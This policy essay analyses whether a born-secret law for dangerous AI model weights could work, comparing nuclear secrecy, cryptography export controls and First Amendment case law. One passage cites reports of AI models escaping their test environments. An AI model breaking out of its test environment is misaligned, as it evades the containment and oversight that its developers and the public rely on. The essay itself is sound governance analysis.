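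Like the uncleared physicist's calculation, the paper could have been secret by law without any official deciding to classify it. The dispute over whether it "was classified" therefore confuses its legal status with what officials did about it. A born-secret regime for AI would create the same confusion whenever a student trained a dangerous model and nobody in government acted.

### Did secrecy slow the spread of weapons?

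In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. There are nine today, and secrecy is only one of many possible explanations for the low number. A 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which the news site Minval carried in Russian, discusses others. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to build a bomb and succeeded. The essay is about treaties and inspections, but its objection to crediting them with the low number applies to secrecy as well.

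Getting enough uranium or plutonium was probably the greatest obstacle to building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, testified in 1945 that it had been harder than building the bomb itself. As Mark and Scher wrote, "atomic weapons required infrastructure". If so, secrecy was most useful where it protected the methods of producing the material, and centrifuges are the best test of this.

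The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a rare attempt to estimate how long secrecy could delay other countries. In 1964 Union Carbide estimated that a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant by itself, but only five with some knowledge of American developments. A less industrial country would need about nine years by itself, or about seven with that knowledge. These estimates imply that secrecy could delay a country by two or three years.

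These estimates came only from a contractor, and in 1960 the same company had expected an industrial country to need about five years in total. A team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide built and ran a small set of linked centrifuges within 15 months. But the team had Zippe's design to work from, so its speed also shows how much one person's knowledge helped. Zippe had brought what he learned in the Soviet Union to the United States, and the Soviet government could do nothing about it.

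The centrifuge agreement held for about fifteen years. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole designs from Urenco's Dutch plant, and his organisation later helped Iran and North Korea. Besides the designs, Pakistan needed secret purchasing networks to get the equipment. Burr says it is disputed how much of a head start Khan's help gave Iran. Still, the theft is strong evidence that a single insider can undo an agreement between four governments.

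Quist's best example of successful secrecy comes from before the Act. In 1940 American physicists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. If they had read the American result, their bomb project might have gone quite differently. But a Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were publishing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

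Some of the scientists who first advised on declassification expected secrecy to be useful only for a short time. In 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman thought there were probably good reasons to control information closely if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country disastrously over about twenty years. In 1946 a group of senior reviewers went further, writing that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

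Secrecy could also slow down the scientists it was meant to help. Leo Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that keeping the project's scientists apart had stopped them from realising in 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for a bomb. He thought that if they had realised it, the United States would probably have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. Szilard disliked the army's rules, and nobody can test his claim, but Quist agrees that separating the scientists significantly delayed at least one part of the project.

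The evidence suggests that nuclear secrecy delayed some countries by a few years but did not stop a determined one. The delay was useful because it gave governments time for diplomacy, inspections and controls on equipment.

### What carries over to model weights

Secrecy is unlikely to delay the spread of AI as much as it delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, because the nuclear delays came largely from the work that remained after a secret leaked. Khan returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs, but his colleagues still had to buy parts, build thousands of centrifuges and make them run together. A model's weights are closer to a finished machine than to a design, and running them takes far less computing power than training them did.

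Inspectors also have some chance of finding a country that has evaded the nuclear secrecy rules, because a secret enrichment plant needs buildings, power and uranium. If a model's weights are copied, the only physical things governments could count are the chips needed to run them. Chips are a weaker check than fissile material because companies use them for many harmless purposes and foreign customers can rent them.

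The nuclear companies' cooperation is also a poor guide to how AI companies would behave. The four centrifuge companies held permits from the Commission, which also set the price in their market. KMS needed the Commission's approval, and USEC leased its plants from the government. A leading AI developer gets most of its money from private customers and investors, so it would have far more to lose from secrecy and would be much more likely to sue. Officials have never had to enforce the born-secret rule against a large company that refused to comply.

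Only a handful of American developers train frontier models, about as many as did private centrifuge research in the 1960s, so officials could easily talk to all of them. The difficulty comes later, when thousands of other companies build products on those models. Minval's essay makes a related point, that nuclear technology has relatively few uses while AI is spreading through almost every industry. The government gave up most reactor secrets within five years to help one industry, so the pressure to release a model useful to so many industries would probably be much greater.

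One nuclear practice that might transfer quite well to AI is the duty in the 1972 notice to report a method once it works, although this would depend on developers testing their models honestly.

The government released the Smyth Report, its public account of the atomic bomb project, in August 1945. The report could include information of real scientific interest that was already widely known or easy for experts to work out, if it also met one further condition. One way to meet it was to show that about 15 competent scientists could discover the information in a college laboratory within a year. An AI agency could similarly ask whether a small team using public methods could build a model as dangerous as the one under review within a few months.

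The political support behind the 1946 Act may be harder to copy. Congress passed it a year after Hiroshima and a few months after news broke of Soviet atomic spying in North America. The essay in Minval points out that AI has had no comparable event, and argues that this year's reports of models escaping their test environments have alarmed Washington but are too remote from most people's lives to sustain support for lasting oversight.

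## Attempts to keep private cryptography research secret

Private nuclear researchers nearly always did what officials asked, but cryptographers, who study how to make and break codes, often refused. The US government began trying to restrict their work in 1977, although many of them had never seen a classified document, and it had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The agency most concerned was the NSA, which intercepts foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. It had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so it relied on export rules, patent law and persuasion.

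### The letter of 1977

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) compares this kind of system to a mailbox with two combinations. Anyone can have the combination for putting messages in, but only the owner has the one that opens the box. The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified. In effect, it considered the idea born secret, although no law made it so.

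British government mathematicians discovered the principle of public-key cryptography a few years before academic researchers did. The government kept their work secret until 1997, but that didn't stop outsiders from making the same discovery.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that the talks might expose the speakers and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, says that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA.

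The institute held the symposium anyway. Faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers, so that the universities would have to back the speakers if there was legal trouble. The government did nothing. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the letter and found that Meyer had written it on his own initiative.

Meyer's reading of the law had some basis. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later admitted that one ambiguity in the export rules could be read to require government review before scholars published, even within the United States. The State Department issued a clarification in 1980.

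### Two secrecy orders

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. If he described the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order didn't say why, how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

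Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order the same month. Their invention was the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio that they could also adapt for telephones. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, several companies had already shown interest in it.

Officials withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October, after both cases attracted press coverage and protests. Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. Middle managers had made the decision, and the agency had no internal way to challenge it. He said he learned of the case from the publicity and then set up a higher-level committee to review such requests.

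The Nicolai order went through the new review, and Inman approved it himself. According to an NSA history quoted in Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's research and communications security branches opposed secrecy, and one senior official argued that too many similar systems were already public. The operations branch wanted the order. Inman explained that where there was uncertainty, "we should err on the side of national security". By contrast, the Energy Department's current rules for nuclear information bar officials from classifying something if there is significant doubt about the need.

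### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

Both orders came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a law review article, describes how the Act extended the secrecy rules of the Second World War into peacetime. The Patent Office screens applications and sends the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. A Federal Register (2025) notice confirms that this is still mandatory.

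A secrecy order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can renew it every year for as long as it thinks secrecy is necessary. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders stay in effect without renewal. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and its legal effect on secrecy orders lasted until March 1979. Agencies could therefore leave orders in place for 27 years without reviewing them.

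In 1963 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, but the order stayed in force until 1975. An AI law that relied on officials to end secrecy once it had become pointless would risk similar delays.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and withdrew 40. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its date, puts the total a year later at 6,543. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, gives the same total. Neither is a strong source, but the total matches the official 2024 count plus the 102 new orders and minus the 30 withdrawals that the web page reports.

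Most invention secrecy orders have nothing to do with cryptography. The NSA requested only 2 of the 674 new orders issued in the five years to September 2024. Private inventors with no government connection, whom officials call "John Does", received 76 of the 674. The John Doe orders are the closest to born-secret classification, because they cover ideas the government neither paid for nor supplied.

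An inventor can claim compensation from the agency for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The inventor can file the claim once the Patent Office has found the invention patentable. If the two sides can't agree, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

The House committee called this right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders its patent board had requested. Officials denied ten outright and settled eight, five of those only after the inventor had sued. The defence agencies argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government didn't buy. More recently, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over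 secrecy orders on a defence against heat-seeking missiles and received $63,000.

The Act applies only to people who seek a patent, so it does not restrict inventors who publish their work instead. Inman told Science magazine in 1978 that if Davida had chosen to publish in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The Act would do little about model weights, because companies protect them as trade secrets and developers who want the public to have them post the files online.

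Scher cites the Invention Secrecy Act, alongside the Atomic Energy Act, as a precedent for making AI researchers submit their work before publication. The Invention Secrecy Act is the weaker precedent because it has never covered academic papers.

### Inman's call for nuclear-style powers

In an interview with Science that October, the first any NSA director had given to the press, Inman indicated that he wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Commission. In a speech the following January, he said that, as far as he knew, no law limited the publication of private cryptographic research within the United States. He feared that academics would rediscover the NSA's codebreaking methods, which would lead foreign governments to improve their codes. He also feared that academics might weaken the United States' own codes.

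Inman's proposal was much milder than the nuclear law he admired. Restrictions would apply only to a small core of critical information, under criteria as clear as security allowed. The government would carry the burden of proof and need a court's approval, and anyone who lost money would receive prompt compensation. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't require any of this before information becomes secret. Inman's conditions would be a reasonable starting point for a born-secret law for AI.

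Davida thought such a line would be hard to draw. He told a House hearing in 1980 that there was often little difference between theory and application in computer science, because a microprocessor could turn an abstract idea into a working machine overnight. David Kahn, a historian of codes, agreed that policing ideas was impossible and said that trying would do more harm than good. Inman conceded that controls wouldn't work unless researchers had agreed to them.

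The NSA also had influence through research funding, because it reviewed cryptography grant proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research. In 1980 it told the NSF that publishing the probable results of work by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of a widely used encryption method, would damage national security. It offered to fund Adleman directly, but he refused, saying he worried about what would happen if the agency later wanted to classify his work.

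The NSF gave him a grant in December 1980, on condition that he report potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days for a review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to the wording, and negotiations lasted until September 1981, when Rivest got his grant on softer terms. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so the dispute was mostly about whether MIT should be required to do so.

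### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman's campaign led the American Council on Education, a university association, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida. The first chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's university when the secrecy order arrived.

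Because the evidence was secret, the NSA asked the group to accept on faith that published cryptography could endanger national security. The members agreed to work on that assumption and voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint. Cipher Deavours, an outside cryptologist who attended a meeting, complained that few members knew the subject and that some had been NSA consultants.

The group considered requiring authors to submit papers to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because its members had no clearances, and hadn't asked for any, so they couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to journals, and the agency would reply promptly, explaining any requested changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's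 director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or comply.

Davida wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He thought nobody could separate basic research from knowledge of actual systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It saw a security problem in only two, and resolved both with the authors. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a fair share of researchers must have cooperated. Davida's fear that review would become compulsory also proved mostly wrong, because Congress never required it. But 46 papers is a small number, and authors with something alarming to publish had the most reason not to submit it. The NSA itself worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that the chance would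 grow as more people entered the field.

Wallerstein, who wrote his account for a National Academies panel, doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and the NSA used cryptography every day and could judge a paper quickly.

AI has some of the same advantages. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 also depends on their cooperation. But no single reviewer understands hacking, viruses, nerve agents and nuclear design. If its weights were public, a model that reviewers missed would also do more damage than a missed paper, because people could use it immediately.

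### Export controls on encryption software

Export controls lasted longer than the attempts to control papers. In the early 1990s encryption software was on the government's list of munitions, so a company usually needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that explaining technical details to a foreigner could also count as an export, even inside the United States.

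In practice, officials readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found the right one in eight days using idle time on computers he had access to. Americans could use 128-bit keys, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a strong version at home and a weak one abroad.

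The government relaxed its export rules on encryption in three main steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 officials dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let banks and some other industries use stronger ones. In January 2000 they let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government. Some rules remain, mostly on sales to foreign governments and sanctioned countries.

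Commercial need was probably the strongest pressure for change. People would not type credit card numbers into a website if a student could eavesdrop on the connection, and American software companies were trying to sell internet products worldwide. The government's compromise, key recovery, failed because few foreign buyers wanted a product whose encryption American officials could unlock.

By the late 1990s, foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products, some as good as anything American companies made. Denying an American company an export licence therefore rarely kept strong encryption from a foreign buyer, and often gave the sale to a competitor.

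Copying made export controls even harder to enforce. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The controls did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a working program.

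The effect of the lawsuits is harder to judge. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, argued that the rules violated their freedom of speech. Mark and Scher describe Bernstein's case. An appeals court sided with him in May 1999, four months before the White House announced the last big relaxation of the rules. The timing suggests the case helped, particularly with source code. But officials had been loosening the rules since 1996, and the change that mattered most to companies covered finished products, which Bernstein wasn't selling.

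Export controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, which gave the NSA more time to read foreign messages. They also weakened everyone's security for much longer. In 2015, fifteen years after the United States relaxed the controls, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

### How model weights compare

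The table compares encryption software in the 1990s with the weights of a weapons-capable model.

| Factor | Encryption software | Model weights | Favours control of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to create | A few skilled people and ordinary computers | Over $100 million for a frontier model, far less for a small or derived one | Yes, for frontier models |
| Ease of copying | Tiny files that fit in a book | Large files that still copy in hours | Only before release |
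| Foreign availability | Equal products on sale abroad | Chinese open-weight models some months behind | For those months |
| Commercial value | Customers needed the program itself | Companies can sell answers and keep the file | Yes for closed models, no for open ones |
| Harm from release | Governments lost access to messages | Possibly mass casualties | Yes, if the uplift is real |

The biggest difference between cryptography and AI is the cost of creating a model. Diffie and Hellman needed time and mathematical talent, so secrecy would have had to cover anyone who might have the same idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Few organisations can spend that much, and officials know who most of them are. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, so watching the companies' weights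 would be far easier than watching their researchers' ideas. This advantage disappears for small biology models and for models that someone has cheaply trained further from public weights.

The size of model files makes them a little easier to control. A 2-terabyte model printed as text would fill more than a billion pages, so nobody will export one in books, as was done with PGP's source code. But the same file takes about four and a half hours to copy over a gigabit connection, and smaller models take minutes. Once a model is on a public website, the government is in the same position as it was with PGP.

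Foreign alternatives currently undermine controls on model weights less than they undermined controls on encryption. Chinese open-weight models trail American ones by months, so keeping an American model secret could delay access to its capabilities by about that long, whereas blocking an American encryption product in 1999 often caused no delay. But if Chinese developers closed the gap, controls on weights might become pointless within a year, and officials took about a decade to accept that this had happened with encryption.

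Commercial pressure against controls on AI models could be weaker or stronger than it was against encryption export controls. Foreign customers had to run encryption software on their own computers, so an export ban meant lost sales. A rule covering only model weights would cost a company like Anthropic, which sells its models' answers, much less than the encryption rules cost software companies. But it would ban the product of a company that publishes its weights. AI companies have far more money and political influence than software companies had in 1996, so they could fight hard against a law that also restricted their models' answers.

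The strongest argument for controlling weapons-capable AI models more tightly than encryption concerns harm to the public. When strong encryption spread, the NSA lost some of its ability to intercept communications, but any harm to the public was indirect, such as a terrorist plot that officials failed to overhear. The same software also protected ordinary people's bank accounts and medical records. Wallerstein noted in 1982 that excessive secrecy could damage national security, because businesses needed good encryption to defend against sabotage. Publishing a weapons-capable model protects far fewer people, and misuse of the model could kill a great many.

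That argument depends on the uplift being real, and the public evidence for it is thin. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no significant gain. The Study Group also had to take the danger on trust, which is partly why it refused to recommend compulsory review. AI researchers would probably react similarly if asked to accept secrecy because of classified tests. The government could reduce the problem by giving a few independent scientists clearances to check the evidence. The Study Group never sought clearances for its own members.

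## Whether the First Amendment allows weights to be made secret

Bernstein and Junger challenged export rules on encryption as limits on speech, and anyone fighting a born-secret law for model weights would probably start from their cases. The First Amendment forbids Congress to pass laws "abridging the freedom of speech", but courts apply it much more strictly to some laws than to others.

If a law restricts something that isn't speech, such as a machine, the government needs only a rational reason. If a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content, judges usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show an important interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. A law that targets speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and no less restrictive way of serving it, and most such laws fail. A prior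 restraint, which stops speech before anyone can hear it, is even harder to defend.

### Source code, object code and weights

No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech. The closest cases concern software, and several depend on the difference between source code, which people can read, and object code, which computers run.

Two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Daniel Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The State Department had at first told him that he needed a licence to publish his encryption method in any form, including a scientific paper. The judges found that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea exactly enough for others to test it. Bernstein's program was unusually harmless. It filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything because it left out a component it needed.

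Mark and Scher say that the Ninth Circuit denied object code First Amendment protection in *Bernstein*, and they compare weights to object code for that reason. They overstate the ruling, which the majority limited to source code. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit quotes a footnote in which the *Bernstein* judges expressed "no opinion" on object code, because they had no evidence of how people used it expressively. The *Bernstein* opinion also isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, which became moot before the rehearing took place.

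In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. However, it thought intermediate scrutiny was enough, because code also performs functions. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

The Second Circuit addressed object code in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that both forms of code can convey information between programmers, but it upheld the ban on distributing the program because Congress had targeted its ability to unlock discs. It also held that instructions from a programmer to a computer, with no human reader, are never protected.

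The most recent rulings are about weapons. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. The Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes how the company continued its legal fight after settling an earlier dispute. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence.

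The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge in February 2026. The judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the person claiming protection shows that the particular use the law burdens is expressive. The company had listed many kinds of file, including plain text about gun laws, without explaining which of the technical ones expressed anything, and it had turned down a chance to rewrite its complaint. The ruling therefore sets a test but does not decide whether gun files would pass it.

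The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, claiming that the Third Circuit created a split among the appeals courts (Defense Distributed, 2026). Its petition asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court gave New Jersey until 11 September to respond (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). If the justices take the case, their answer could matter more for weights than anything courts have said so far.

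### The argument over weights

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. People don't discuss a model's weights one by one, and developers don't use them to express ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, agrees that weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. Weights are even harder for people to read than object code.

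Mark and Scher's legal conclusions warrant some caution. The page that introduces their work, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), calls it "a starting point for future work" and says the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise.

The best argument for protection is that a language model is unlike other software because its function is to produce language. One essay in Lawfare calls such models "models of expressive activity" and argues that they have a clear claim to strict scrutiny, though its author concedes that the point is contestable. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A developer could argue that it does something similar when it chooses a model's training data and trains the model to answer in a certain way.

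This argument is stronger for a model's tone or political balance than for its knowledge of chemistry. A company that builds a general assistant doesn't set out to say anything about nerve agents, and a born-secret law would apply regardless of the views the model expresses. The developer could still express its own views in any other way.

Some researchers would have a stronger First Amendment claim than the companies. People who study how models work inside examine weights, and they publish small models alongside papers so that others can check their findings. Bernstein used his code in a similar way. Under the Third Circuit's test, the First Amendment might protect a file when a laboratory posts it to support a paper but not when a company posts the same file for customers to run.

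Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, rightly finds it unclear whether weights are speech. The appeals courts disagree even about ordinary code. But the government would have the stronger argument in a case about a large commercial model.

### Stopping publication in advance

If a court did treat weights as speech, a rule against publishing them would raise the problem of prior restraint. The modern law begins with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper under a statute against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" publications, and the Supreme Court struck the statute down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes allowed a few exceptions, writing that nobody would doubt that in wartime the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

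In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. All nine justices wrote separately, and in its short joint opinion the court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

The test lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart voted against the government because he couldn't say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Damage from publishing weights would easily count as irreparable, since nobody can recall the copies. It would be much harder to call it direct and immediate. Someone who downloaded a weapons-capable model would still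 have to run it, follow its advice, obtain materials and build something that works, which might take years or never happen.

A born-secret law could give the government statutory authority to seek an injunction, an advantage it lacked in the Pentagon Papers case. Justice White stressed in that case that Congress had not authorised one. The Atomic Energy Act does authorise injunctions, and Congress could write the same power into a law on weights.

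Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic restraint forbids publication outright, and they put the classification of AI research in this group. An administrative restraint requires a licence before publication, and they put government approval for releasing a model or selling access to it in this second group. They expect courts to accept a licensing requirement if it comes with fair procedures. A born-secret law would not fit neatly into either group, because it forbids publication from the start but allows officials to lift the ban.

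### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one American court has stopped a publication under the born-secret rule. The publication was an article written for The Progressive, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, that explained in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer without a security clearance who had spent months interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees and touring nuclear plants. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy did little for security and kept the public out of debates about nuclear weapons.

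A draft reached the Energy Department in early 1979, partly because the magazine wanted officials to check its accuracy. The department said the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued in March. The government accepted that much of the material was public but, as Zhang and Henderson note, objected to the way the article combined it. Hans Bethe, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, supported the government in a statement. Other scientists, supporting the defence, said any competent physicist could find the same ideas in the open literature.

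Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order and then, on 26 March, a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He compared the information to the troop movements in *Near*, saying that war by machines had largely replaced war by foot soldiers. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

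He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical documents. In that case, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no statute had allowed an injunction. Here the Act allowed one, and he believed that the government had also met Stewart's test. Much of his reasoning, however, rested on comparing two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe cherished rights, he wrote, while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

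In May a researcher working with the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with similar information on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The department said someone had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected material on nuclear weapons, then described much the same ideas in a letter to a senator. A small Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and the appeals court, which had heard arguments that week, dismissed the appeal without ruling. The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue.

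United States v. Progressive is a weak precedent. A single trial judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary order, which only had to keep matters as they were until a full trial, and no higher court reviewed it. Warren compared the harm of wrongly allowing publication with the harm of wrongly blocking it, a method that would justify nearly any restraint if the government described a bad enough disaster. He also in effect dropped the requirement that the harm be "direct" and "immediate", since even on his account it depended on a foreign country's weapons programme succeeding years later.

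The injunction lasted less than six months. That delay mattered little for a weapon that was already 27 years old, but it would cover much of a model's useful life. Hansen could also reproduce Morland's ideas at his own desk, but nobody could reproduce a frontier model that way. An injunction on unreleased weights might therefore work better than the one on the article.

Courts have had few other chances to examine the rule. Mark and Scher note that a trial over secrets can reveal more of them, so officials often deal with leaks quietly. When prosecutors do act, they tend to use other laws. In 2008 the FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, an American accused of passing documents to Israel, some of which contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

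### Forbidding publication of the weights

A ban on publishing weights would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most. Some judges would hold that weights aren't speech, while others would follow *Corley* and treat the ban as aimed at what the file does. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the second view, arguing that limits on transmitting weights target the dangerous capabilities that weights enable. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. *Corley* supports this, but the *Bernstein* majority ruled the other way.

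A developer would reply that the law does depend on content, even if it is described as regulating a "capability." To decide whether a model is covered, officials would ask it questions about weapons and grade its answers. Only models that gave useful answers would be secret.

Two Supreme Court decisions would shape the response. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), activists wanted to teach a Kurdish group on the government's terrorist list how to use international law peacefully. A federal statute made it a crime to give listed groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The Court rejected the government's argument that the statute regulated only conduct, because whether the activists broke the law depended on what they taught, and it applied something stricter than intermediate scrutiny. It still upheld the statute, six to three, and gave considerable weight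 to the government's judgement about how terrorist groups benefit from help.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it shut down in the United States. The court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting data on the app's 170 million American users, a concern unrelated to what those users said. The justices accepted Congress's predictions about the risk without requiring proof that China had misused the data.

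The government would want to defend a weights law by analogy to the TikTok case. That analogy works if Congress's main concern is theft by foreign intelligence services. It is weaker if the concern is what a stranger could learn from the model, and *Holder* would then be the closer precedent. The law would probably survive under either case, because preventing mass-casualty weapons is about as strong an interest as a government can have, and judges rarely second-guess national security officials on facts that courts can't check.

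The ban could still fail First Amendment review if the government could not show that it achieves anything. If a comparable Chinese model were already free to download, the government would struggle to explain how keeping an American one secret made anyone safer. It would have the same problem if its only evidence of uplift came from written tests, because the 2025 trial with novices found no significant benefit. A law that used the moving baseline, and lifted secrecy once the public had an equally capable model, would be much easier to defend than one that kept models secret indefinitely.

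### Forbidding the sale of access

Paying chatbot customers receive text but not the model's weights, so a ban on selling access would affect more speech than a ban on publishing the weights.

It is disputed whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025, in a lawsuit that a Florida mother brought after her son's suicide, a federal judge declined to hold at an early stage that it was. The judge wrote that the company being sued had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper by a group that campaigns for light regulation of technology, says the judge reached this view "in the teeth of law and logic". Mark and Scher think that a model has no speech rights of its own, but that a person who uses one to write or think probably keeps theirs.

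The First Amendment also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign authors had no obvious First Amendment claim, but the recipients did. A court could likewise protect a chatbot's customers without deciding whether the chatbot itself is a speaker. Limiting the ban to foreign customers wouldn't avoid the problem, because an American's right to speak includes speaking to people abroad, as the Ninth Circuit noted.

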